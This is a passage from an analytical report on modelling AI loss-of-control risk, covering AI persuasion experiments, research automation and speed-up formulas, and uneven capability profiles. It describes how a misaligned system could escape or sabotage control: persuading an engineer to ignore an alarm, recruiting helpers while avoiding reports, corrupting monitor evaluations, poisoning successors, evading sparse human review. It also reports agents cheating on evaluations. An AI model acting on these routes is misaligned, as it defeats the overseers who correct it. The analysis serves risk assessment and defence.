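### Many people, key people and helpers

A system could use persuasion in at least three ways, and each calls for a different measurement.

| Use | Example | What to measure |
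|---|---|---|
| Shifting many people slightly | Building public support for giving AI systems more authority | Average change in opinion, share of people reached, and how long the change lasts |
| Persuading a key person | Getting an engineer to dismiss an alarm | Chance that one particular person, who may be suspicious, agrees |
| Recruiting helpers | Getting someone to rent a server | How many people help for each person who reports the request |

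A system's effect on public opinion depends as much on its reach as on its skill. If a conversation with the system moves a voter's opinion by 13 points, but only 5% of voters have such a conversation, average opinion moves by 0.65 points. That might decide a very close vote, but it would not stop a determined government from shutting the system down. Mass persuasion is probably most relevant to passive loss of control, which depends on how willing people are to hand over decisions.

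A system's average persuasive effect is weak evidence of whether it could persuade a specific person whose cooperation it needs. It might persuade thousands of strangers and still fail with the one engineer who controls its permissions, and it can't look for someone more gullible if nobody else has that authority.

With helpers, the system can choose from a large number of people, but any of them might report it. Suppose it approaches strangers one at a time. Each helps with probability h and reports it with probability r, and a report ends the attempt. If it can keep asking, the chance that it finds a helper before anyone reports it is

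P(helper first) = h / (h + r)

If 1 person in 1,000 would help and 1 in 100 would report the request, the chance of finding a helper before anyone reports it is 9%. If only 1 in 10,000 would report it, the chance is 91%. An evaluator who records only how often people agree will therefore miss the reporting rate, which the analyst also needs. A skilled recruiter could lower that rate by making the request look ordinary. For example, someone who rents a server to an apparently normal customer sees nothing to report.

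### AI systems against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or AI persuader, and then rated their agreement again. These conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic, and the researchers measured how much further each kind of persuader shifted people's ratings than the control conversation did.

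| Persuaders | Effect on agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 to 14, depending on the comparison |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They were then coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching increased their persuasive effect by only about one point, which could be due to chance. In the main analysis, none of the 275 humans had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

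The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control conversation, Claude raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers raised it by about 7p, so Claude was more than three times as effective. The exact ratio is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5p to 11.6p.

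### What makes the systems persuasive

Most of the advantage over experts seems to come from how much information the systems can provide. The systems wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

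Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of claims mattered more than their accuracy. Participants whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to think the partner had lied.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, found a similar pattern after testing 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Giving it information about the participant added less than one point, whichever method the researchers used.

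Size also mattered less than one might expect. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that the team thinks differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The team built a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. Using its choices raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, matching or exceeding that of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

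These results are a reason not to rely on a general index for persuasion. An evaluator who tested a small model without this extra training would also underestimate how persuasive it could become.

The results also suggest that a company could protect itself by limiting the length and speed of the messages its agents send to staff. This might remove much of the agents' advantage over human experts, but an agent as persuasive as a coached champion debater could still be dangerous.

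### How long the effects last

In the 2025 study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on opinions remained after one month. The 2026 team contacted participants again five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who responded, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

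This decay matters most for mass persuasion, since public support for AI authority would have to last. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect. People who talk to the same system every day at work could respond differently from people who had one conversation in a survey.

A key person may only need to stay persuaded for a few minutes. An engineer who regrets approving a transfer cannot always undo it, and a revealed password remains useful until someone changes it. A helper who rents a server for the system, however, has to stay persuaded for as long as the system needs that server.

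### People on their guard

Neither study tests whether an AI system can persuade someone who has a reason to resist. The 2026 team did not tell participants whether their partner was human or AI, and none of the participants was protecting anything. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect. But a label only identifies the writer, while a warning that the writer may be trying to escape gives the reader a reason to refuse even a very good argument.

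The 2026 results weakly suggest that knowledge of an issue reduces AI's advantage over human persuaders. The AI lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. An engineer deciding whether to grant an AI system access would usually know the subject well and could check the system's claims before replying.

Organisations can also make persuasion harder by requiring a second approval. If a system has a 10% chance of persuading each of two people and the outcomes are independent, its chance of persuading both is 1%. If the same argument works on both or neither, the chance remains 10%. The true figure probably lies between these, since colleagues tend to share beliefs and pressures.

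A more relevant experiment would give participants control over a permission, warn them that an AI system will try to get it, and pay them for refusing. It would measure the share of people who give in, which an analyst could use much more directly than an average change in opinion. The system should have days or weeks to try, because a real one might have longer than 14 minutes.

### Persuasion as a substitute for other skills

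Persuasion has a special role because people can supply things that a system lacks. A person can pass an identity check on its behalf, plug in a machine, or grant it a permission. Suppose a system can complete a step by itself with probability d, or get a person to complete it with probability p. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

P(step) = 1 − (1 − d) × (1 − p)

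A system working alone needs a 50% success rate to have an even chance of completing the step. If it also has a 30% chance of finding someone to do it, its own success rate needs to be only about 29%. An analyst who sets a safe limit on cyber skill by testing a model without access to people will therefore set it too high for a model that can talk to them.

Persuasion can also replace stealth, because a system might not need to hide a suspicious action if it can convince the reviewer that the action was harmless. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that systems with misaligned objectives could influence the people who audit them.

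The people a system persuades to help it can't supply every skill it lacks. They work at human speed, so they would be of little use in an attack that requires thousands of quick decisions. The system also needs a way to contact them, which usually depends on its affordances.

### The disagreement between OpenAI, Google and the European Union

AI developers and regulators have made different decisions about persuasion, mostly because they are classifying harms. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which set out the risks the company would track, included persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would deal with it through rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

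Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy to qualify for tracking. The *Preparedness Framework* states that persuasion risks do not meet these criteria, without specifying which ones they fail, and that many of these risks require society-wide solutions. Severity is a more likely obstacle than measurability, because OpenAI sets the bar for severity at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Given the experiments above, measurability is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

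The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes the change in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objecting that OpenAI did not even make persuasion one of its research categories, which it uses for risks it wants to understand better. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue.

By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the level covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Google's April 2026 revision, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps the level but calls it exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage. Google advises against very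 costly security for such models, partly because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself.

A capability term requires measuring a model's skill at manipulation separately from its propensity to manipulate. Google DeepMind (March 2026) described a study with human participants that separately measured how effective a model's manipulation was and how readily the model used it.

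The European Union's Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation separately from loss of control, which Uuk and colleagues describe as one of the Code's four systemic risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) similarly puts manipulation under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions, but it also lists persuasion among the capabilities that could contribute to loss of control. Persuasion fits both categories because it can serve either a person misusing a system or a system acting against human control.

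None of these decisions is a good reason to leave persuasion out of the capability term. Persuading an employee to reveal a password would fall far below OpenAI's bar for severe harm, but it could make an escape possible. OpenAI partly recognises this in its research category for long-range autonomy, which covers long sequences of undirected actions, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". Social engineering means tricking people into giving access or information.

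Google's manipulation level covers only misuse. For misalignment, the company tracks stealth, situational awareness and AI research. Google defines stealth as the ability to circumvent basic oversight, so a model that could persuade an overseer to ignore an alarm might count as stealthy. But a test of hidden actions might not detect that skill. Evaluators should test persuasion separately on any pathway where a person can stop the system or give it something it needs.

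### The distance from opinion change to takeover

A participant can move from 40 to 53 on a question about policy without doing anything differently, so a 13-point change in agreement does not mean a 13% chance that someone will obey. The donation experiment is closer to what the capability term should measure, but giving away part of a small bonus is very different from risking a job or a prison sentence. In that experiment, Claude raised the share of people who donated anything by only 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did.

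The experiments also left out methods that could make a real system more persuasive, such as impersonating a colleague, using stolen private messages, offering money or making threats. Hackenburg and colleagues studied only strangers, and note that existing relationships can make messages unusually effective. An agent that has worked reliably with an engineer for a year may have earned more trust than a 14-minute conversation could create. The small benefit of personalisation in the 2025 study is weak evidence against this, because the models knew only participants' initial opinions and some basic personal details.

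The experiments measure roughly the right skill for mass persuasion, where the main uncertainties are reach and duration. They are less informative about recruiting helpers, since nobody measured how many people would report a suspicious request. They provide very little evidence about persuading key people. METR found that company agents were poor at modelling an adversary, which gives some reason to think they would struggle to persuade a suspicious engineer.

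An analyst could reasonably score current systems highly on changing opinions and still put their chance of persuading a particular engineer anywhere from 0.1% to 20%. If a pathway to loss of control requires persuading that engineer, its estimated probability would then vary by a factor of 200, even if the analyst knew the systems' other skills exactly.

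## AI research automation as an indirect capability

AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of developing better AI systems. A model that discovers a cheaper way to train language models could make the next model better at almost everything, including the other skills on Bostrom's list. The discovery would not itself get the model past a security measure or a person, as intrusion or persuasion can.

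Most of the effect of automating AI research therefore belongs in the growth rate of the capability profile. Research skill needs its own level in the profile only on pathways where a system undermines control through its research.

### Research speed-up as a growth rate

The research speed-up is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the pace of AI progress. If it stays constant, a skill's level after t years is

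level(t) = level(0) + growth × research speed-up × t

Suppose a skill is 30 index points short of a dangerous level and would grow by 15 points a year without any speed-up from AI research automation. It would reach that level in two years, or in one year if automation made research twice as fast. An analyst who looks only at today's score cannot tell these two cases apart.

If the speed-up changes over time, the formula still works with the average speed-up over the period. A speed-up that starts at 1 and doubles every year would close the 30-point gap in about 15 months.

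Automated AI research speeds up progress across the whole AI industry, or at least across a whole company. If a model tries to escape next year, its skills will depend on the people and AI systems that built it, whether or not it is good at research itself. An analyst should therefore apply the same speed-up to forecasts for every model a company will build, including models that would fail a research test.

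Automating AI research will improve some capabilities more than others. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the wider economy. They think progress could accelerate more on tasks with easily checked results, such as coding and much of mathematics, than on other tasks.

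Intrusion resembles the easily checked tasks, because an attacker either gains access or does not. Persuading a colleague over several months is different, since a developer has to wait for real people to react. An analyst can allow for this by giving each skill a number p between 0 and 1 for how much of the speed-up reaches it:

yearly gain = growth × (1 + p × (research speed-up − 1))

If research runs three times as fast, a skill with p = 1 closes the 30-point gap in 8 months, while one with p = 0.2 takes 17 months. These values of p are guesses, because nobody has measured p for any takeover-relevant skill.

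### Counting research skill twice

A risk model can easily count research skill twice, once directly and once through the later skills it produced. Suppose an attempt that depends on intrusion has a 10% chance of success when the system is 15 points short of the dangerous level, and a 50% chance when it reaches that level. If the system is now 30 points short and normally gains 15 points a year, its chance of success would be 10% after a year at the normal pace and 50% after a year at double that pace.

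The 50% estimate already includes everything that faster research contributed, so the system's excellence at AI research gives the analyst no basis for raising it to 80%. Similarly, an existing system's test scores already reflect all the research that went into it, and adding credit for that research would count it twice.

A less obvious double count can come from the growth rate. If AI assistance was already making research 1.2 times as fast during the years the analyst used to estimate the 15 points, the 15 includes that speedup. If assistance now makes research 2.4 times as fast as it would be without AI, the correct multiplier is 2.4 ÷ 1.2, or 2, which gives 30 points a year. Using 2.4 would count the earlier speedup twice and give 36.

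Research skill should count separately when it lets a system improve itself after its attempt begins. For example, an escaped model might fine-tune itself on rented computers to get better at fraud. Training a successor from scratch would be much harder, because large training runs need enormous amounts of hardware and can take three months or more. A rogue deployment inside an AI company would have better hardware nearby, but would have to use it without anyone noticing.

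### Corrupting safety work and shaping successors

An AI system that does research can also undermine control directly. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) describes ways a system used to develop AI could cause loss of control, and covers only those in which the system carries out the harmful actions itself. The main concern is that a system whose goals differ from its developer's could pass those goals on to its successors.

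The map applies to a system that meets three conditions, labeled here in the terms of the basic risk model: its developer uses it for AI research (an affordance), it is highly capable (a capability), and it is both misaligned and prone to scheme (a propensity). Scheming means taking covert actions in pursuit of goals the developer does not share.

Here too, access is likely to grow with skill. A model that is very good at preparing training data for its successor may get access to the data, the training code and the tests meant to catch its mistakes. Apollo Research does not assume that such a system would perform every action perfectly or avoid detection, so the map shows routes to loss of control without estimating how often they would succeed.

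Success would depend on the model's ability to predict research results. For example, a model testing whether a new monitor catches deception could choose deceptive examples that are easy to recognise, making the monitor appear much better than it is. To do this undetected, it would have to predict how the monitor will perform and what results its reviewers will believe. Shaping a successor is probably harder, because the model would also have to predict how a change in training will affect behaviour, which human researchers often cannot do.

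An ordinary research benchmark measures only part of a model's ability to sabotage safety research. A better test would give the model real safety projects, instruct it to corrupt some of them, and record how often reviewers missed the corruption. That rate could enter the capability term for the sabotage pathway without double counting, because sabotage is the attempt being modeled in that pathway.

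Reviewers may also become worse at noticing problems. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that people who take less part in AI research could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find problems, and that misaligned systems could then "poison" the development of their successors.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* cites Anthropic figures showing that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. One automated system checks every action before the agent carries it out, and another reviews the records afterwards. The second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and people look at about 50 of the most serious. A model that could make sabotage look like an ordinary research mistake would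 therefore probably have to fool only other AI systems.

### EleutherAI's model of cooperative and uncooperative labour

In August 2026, EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a mathematical model of whether the AI systems that build future AI will stay cooperative. In the model, cooperative labour supports human oversight and tends to produce successors that do the same, while uncooperative labour does the opposite. EleutherAI classifies each task separately, so a single system can supply both kinds of labour.

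The main variable is q_u, the uncooperative share of all AI labour. The cooperative share is q_c = 1 − q_u, and q_h is the amount of human labour relative to AI labour. The model measures time by the growth of AI labour, so a prime (′) means the change while AI labour grows by a factor of about 2.7. The core equations are

G = k_cu × q_c + k_hu × q_h + k_uu × q_u

F_u = (1 − O_fix) × G

F = q_c + q_h + k_uu × q_u − δ × O_fix × G

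q_u′ = γ × (F_u / F − q_u)

G is the uncooperative labour that would arise if nobody intercepted any. Some comes from leakage, in which cooperative AI systems (at rate k_cu) and people (at rate k_hu) accidentally produce uncooperative successors. The rest comes from existing uncooperative labour, which reproduces at rate k_uu. EleutherAI's central estimate of k_uu is 1, meaning uncooperative labour reproduces as effectively as cooperative labour.

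O_fix is the fraction of uncooperative behaviour that developers have found and fixed. F_u is the new uncooperative labour that remains after those fixes, and F is all new labour. The constant δ is the fraction of intercepted work that is wasted rather than made cooperative, and γ sets how quickly new systems replace old ones. In the last equation, the uncooperative share of labour moves towards the uncooperative share of new labour.

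How much developers can fix depends on a race between monitoring and evasion:

O_fix = s / (b + s + e)

b′ = F_m / F − ρ × b − b

s′ = ρ × b − s

e′ = F_e / F − e

Here b stands for problems that developers know about but have not fixed, s for problems they have fixed, and e for everything that makes misbehaviour hard to see. Developers fix known problems at rate ρ. People and cooperative AI produce new monitoring, F_m = c_m × (q_c + q_h / a), where a is AI skill at the task relative to human skill. New obstacles to monitoring are F_e = c_0 × F + d × c_m × q_u. The first term comes from the growing complexity of AI systems, and the second from deliberate evasion. The factor d is the advantage of evasion over monitoring.

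The uncooperative share can rise as people do less of the work. For example, suppose that 5% of AI labour is uncooperative, both leakage rates are 6%, δ is 0.7, and developers have fixed 28% of the problems. If there is five times as much human labour as AI labour, about 5% of new production is uncooperative, so the share barely changes. If human labour is negligible, 7.9% of new production is uncooperative, so the share grows. This is because human work, although it leaks too, has no uncooperative part that reproduces itself.

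Under EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%. The group treats anything above 10% as high risk, and the share passes that level roughly 1.4 years after AI labour overtakes human labour. The starting share does not affect the long-run result. Halving the leakage from AI labour, roughly tripling monitoring, or fixing known problems about six times as fast would each keep the share below 10%.

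These inputs are very uncertain. The model assumes that all misbehaviour reproduces itself in later systems, which EleutherAI says is not true today. If only a tenth of misbehaviour did so, the share would settle at around 1.5%. The model also assumes that leakage rates and safety policies never change, although a company that saw misbehaviour rising would presumably respond.

EleutherAI also ran the model many times with different plausible inputs, and 35% of the runs ended with a share below 10%. Observed misbehaviour gave some warning. Of the runs where it was at or below today's level when AI labour matched human labour, 60% ended well, compared with 29% of the others. But every good run had a bad counterpart with almost the same observed misbehaviour, so a clean record would not prove that development was safe.

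The 25% is a share of labour, so an analyst should not use it as the chance that an attempt succeeds. It mostly describes propensity, because it depends on how often systems act against oversight. The capability term corresponds more closely to k_uu and d, which describe how well uncooperative systems reproduce themselves and avoid detection. EleutherAI has little direct evidence about either.

### How much AI research Claude does

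The growth-rate formula requires a figure for the research speed-up, but so far companies have mostly published other measures. The best known is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which grades work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading", the model can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

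Mint reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least does large parts of a task under close direction, but none of it reached AL5.

Anthropic produced these ratings itself from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. If Claude overrates its own contribution, the true share could be lower. That bias alone would not easily explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, unless the bias also grew.

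Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its AI progress, but other measures suggest larger changes. Chan and colleagues report Anthropic's figures for AI-written code, and Cunningham and colleagues collect several productivity estimates.

| Measure | Reported result |
|---|---|
| AI share of approved code at Anthropic | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 |
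| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
| Productivity gain that Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times |
| Productivity gain that technical workers reported in a METR survey | 1.4 to 2 times |

None of these is a research speed-up. An engineer who merges eight times as much code has not necessarily made eight times as much progress, because AI systems may write longer code or do work that nobody would have bothered with before.

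In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey about model use provided little evidence on the overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the wording and lack of detail in its questions, and noted that its earlier research had found people bad at answering similar questions accurately. It also faulted the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Measuring how much AI speeds up research would capture this effect, which a threshold set at full automation would miss.

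Public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is accelerating AI development, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The paper describes one such benchmark, CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, also finds the existing evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting research automation, and notes that most of it comes from companies' voluntary disclosures.

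### The bottleneck formula

One possible reason for the conflict is that automating part of a job leaves the rest to be done at the old speed. If AI makes a fraction f of working time s times as fast, the overall speed-up is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If 26% of working time became instantaneous, the remaining 74% would still take as long as before, so overall speed would rise only 1.35-fold. Amdahl's law describes this limit.

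| Share of working time affected | Overall speed-up if that part becomes 5 times as fast | Overall speed-up if that part becomes instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.26 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 10 |

This calculation helps explain how Claude could lead a quarter of the work without doubling the pace. The speedups in the table are less reassuring at higher levels of automation. If the automated part takes no time, going from nothing to 26% automation raises the overall speed by about a third, while going from 80% to 90% doubles it. A company could therefore automate most of its research with only modest acceleration, then speed up a great deal by automating the rest.

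The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. Anthropic could let Claude review more code, but each human review this replaces is one fewer point at which a person might notice sabotage. The incentive to remove bottlenecks can therefore weaken safeguards.

The 1.35 figure is only an illustration, because shares of tasks are not shares of time. Suppose a team has 100 tasks and AI makes 26 of them instantaneous. If those 26 used to take an hour each and the other 74 take ten hours each, the team works about 1.04 times as fast. If the 26 used to take ten hours each and the others take one, it works about 4.5 times as fast. Converting Anthropic's index into a speed-up therefore requires knowing how long the tasks used to take.

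The formula also leaves out some effects. Claude saves time on tasks it helps with but does not lead, so the true speed-up would be higher, though the time spent supervising Claude would reduce it. A team with cheap AI labour might run many more experiments instead of finishing the same tasks sooner. If researchers spend much of their time waiting for computations to finish, faster coding will not help them much.

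### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

Better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI. Whether this loop strengthens itself determines whether the speed-up stays near its present value or keeps rising. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would continue to speed up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Their condition is

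(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

Algorithmic efficiency is higher when developers need less computing power to reach a given capability. Each factor is an elasticity, roughly the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. They use 6.5 for the response of capability to efficiency, which means that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The condition therefore holds if each extra index point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Based on engineers' reports about AI assistance, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since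 coding agents appeared.

Suppose that efficiency triples and models gain 7 points. At 9% per point, AI multiplies research effort by about 1.9. But the next tripling will take three times the effort to come as quickly as the last, because the easier improvements are already gone. AI's contribution falls short of that, so progress would slow without more people or computers. At 15% per point, AI would supply roughly the whole threefold increase.

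The team concludes that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, but appear to be strengthening. The estimate is sensitive to the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. The team uses threefold a year, but also cites a figure of tenfold a year for the whole development process. Using the tenfold figure would cut the required gain to about 7% per point, below the estimated 9%.

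However, research effort may be growing faster than the team assumed. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort were growing fivefold a year, the required gain would rise to about 23%.

Even a loop that crosses the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose training consists of two processes with equal costs, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total cost by 45%, and making it free reduces the total by half. After that, progress depends on the process that AI cannot improve. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

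A temporary speedup in AI progress could be enough for loss of control. At three times the normal pace, the skill in the earlier example would close its 30-point gap in eight months. The risk at that point would be the same even if progress later returned to normal.

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, are more worried about what comes next. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They focus on one driven by better software alone, because new software can be used in research almost immediately, while new chips take years.

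Chan and colleagues' main calculation starts after AI has fully automated AI research. The result depends on r, the return to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the growing AI workforce more than makes up for the increasing difficulty of new discoveries, while progress slows if r is below 1. They cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, based on historical data from three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, the pace would increase tenfold within about 1.5 years, so that a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

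The two papers disagree less than their tone suggests. Chan and colleagues also say productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, although newer systems are probably approaching it. The papers differ mainly in the situation they examine. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop while people still do much of the work, whereas the calculation with r assumes people are no longer needed.

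Computing power is the most important uncertainty in the case for an explosion. Researchers have to run experiments to test ideas, and a larger AI workforce does not create more chips to run them on. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that an explosion from software alone is impossible if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they do, because small experiments sometimes predict what will work at a larger scale, and more research could improve those predictions.

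AI research is also still some way from being fully automated. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete. They report tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, according to the title of a November 2026 update cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

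Given this range, an analyst should run the risk model with several speed-ups rather than one. At speed-ups of 1.3, 2 and 10, the 30-point gap would close in about 18 months, 12 months and 10 weeks respectively. The analyst can then give each scenario a probability and recalculate the risk. Ryan Greenblatt's published figures similarly vary with the research speed-up.

### Less time to respond

Faster AI research can increase risk even if AI systems would eventually reach a dangerous level of skill anyway. People use the time before that point to improve monitoring, fix vulnerable software, write laws and decide whether to continue. Faster research leaves them less time, so safeguards may be weaker when AI systems reach that level.

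Suppose evaluators notice a skill when it is 10 points below the dangerous level, and it grows by 15 points a year at the normal pace. The developer needs a new safeguard that takes a median of six months to build. The chance that the safeguard isn't ready before the skill reaches the dangerous level follows the same formula as the chance that defenders fail to stop a cyber attack in time.

| Research speed-up | Warning time | Chance that the safeguard is not ready |
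|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 40% |
| 2 | 4 months | 63% |
| 10 | 24 days | 91% |

The final level of skill is the same in every row. An analyst should record the difference in warning time under safeguards, because raising the system's skill score for the shorter warning would be another double count.

The table assumes that safeguards take as long to build as they do now, which is too pessimistic where AI can help build them. Chan and colleagues expect that defences could keep pace with attacks in largely digital areas such as cyber security. They are more concerned about defences that depend on physical work. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and deliver every dose of a vaccine.

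Several defences against loss of control also depend on how quickly people can make decisions. AI can write a better monitor overnight, but staff still have to decide whether to trust it, and a government may need months to agree on a rule.

How developers divide their resources also matters. According to Mint, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its computing power for AI research to safety work during one week in July 2026, and about 12% of the portion used for AI-driven research. Those shares do not show how fast safety research is advancing, since some of it relies more on people than on computers. If AI speeds up other research more than safety work, the gap between what systems can do and what people can control will widen even if the shares stay the same.

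Preparing in advance can recover some of the lost time. In the example, a developer that had finished the safeguard before the warning would be ready however fast progress was. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments make plans beforehand and activate them as evidence arrives, because progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking. This approach depends on detecting the acceleration early, but companies first use the relevant systems internally, where outsiders may not see them. Chan and colleagues therefore propose that companies report how much of their research is done by AI and how quickly their algorithms are improving.

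## Uneven capability profiles

Current AI systems are already much better at some skills than others, and faster AI research would probably improve some skills more than others. An average across skills can therefore be a poor guide to whether a system could complete a particular attempt, because the attempt may depend on one of the system's weakest skills.

### Strong and weak skills in company agents

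The clearest evidence of uneven capabilities is METR's finding that AI companies' agents were much better at easily checked software work than at strategic judgement, stealth or modelling adversaries. METR drew on six benchmarks, information from the companies, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. One benchmark, MirrorCode, requires agents to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents can do this for programs that would take a person weeks to recreate.

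An agent working on a program can test it after every change and fix any errors. An agent hiding from investigators gets much less feedback, since it may not learn that a hiding place was bad until investigators find it there. The same difference affects training. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, so developers can easily improve models on them through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

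The weak skills probably also explain why METR thought the agents could start a small rogue deployment but not hide or sustain a large one, although METR does not draw this connection in its progress report. Starting a few unauthorised processes is mostly technical work, while hiding many of them requires anticipating where investigators will look. If stealth was the obstacle, better software engineering alone would have changed METR's conclusion very little.

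Another possible explanation is that defenders have a large advantage because they can switch off their own machines. To compare the two explanations, evaluators could have a human expert make the agent's strategic decisions in a simulation and see whether the deployment lasts much longer.

These agents do their hardest thinking in written text, so a model could score high on planning in an ordinary test but much lower when it has to plan without writing anything monitors can read. The lower score is the relevant one for steps that require secret planning.

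Even the scores on strong skills may be too high. METR found that in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated.

### Time horizons in different domains

METR's 2025 study compared time horizons across nine existing benchmarks, plus data on Tesla's self-driving software.

| Domain | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
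| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website built for people | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |

By these ratios, a model with a 100-minute horizon for software would have a horizon of 1 to 2.5 minutes for operating a computer. This gap matters for loss of control because a system trying to rent servers or open accounts may have to use websites built for people. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives an example from about the same generation of models. People took a median of 112 seconds on the simple computer tasks in the OSWorld benchmark and scored about 73%, while the best AI systems scored a little over 40%.

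A narrow defect may explain part of the gap. The OSWorld paper attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. However, METR notes that inaccurate clicking may not explain the similarly poor results on WebArena, where models could read the page's underlying structure. If one defect does hold back a whole skill, fixing it could improve that skill suddenly.

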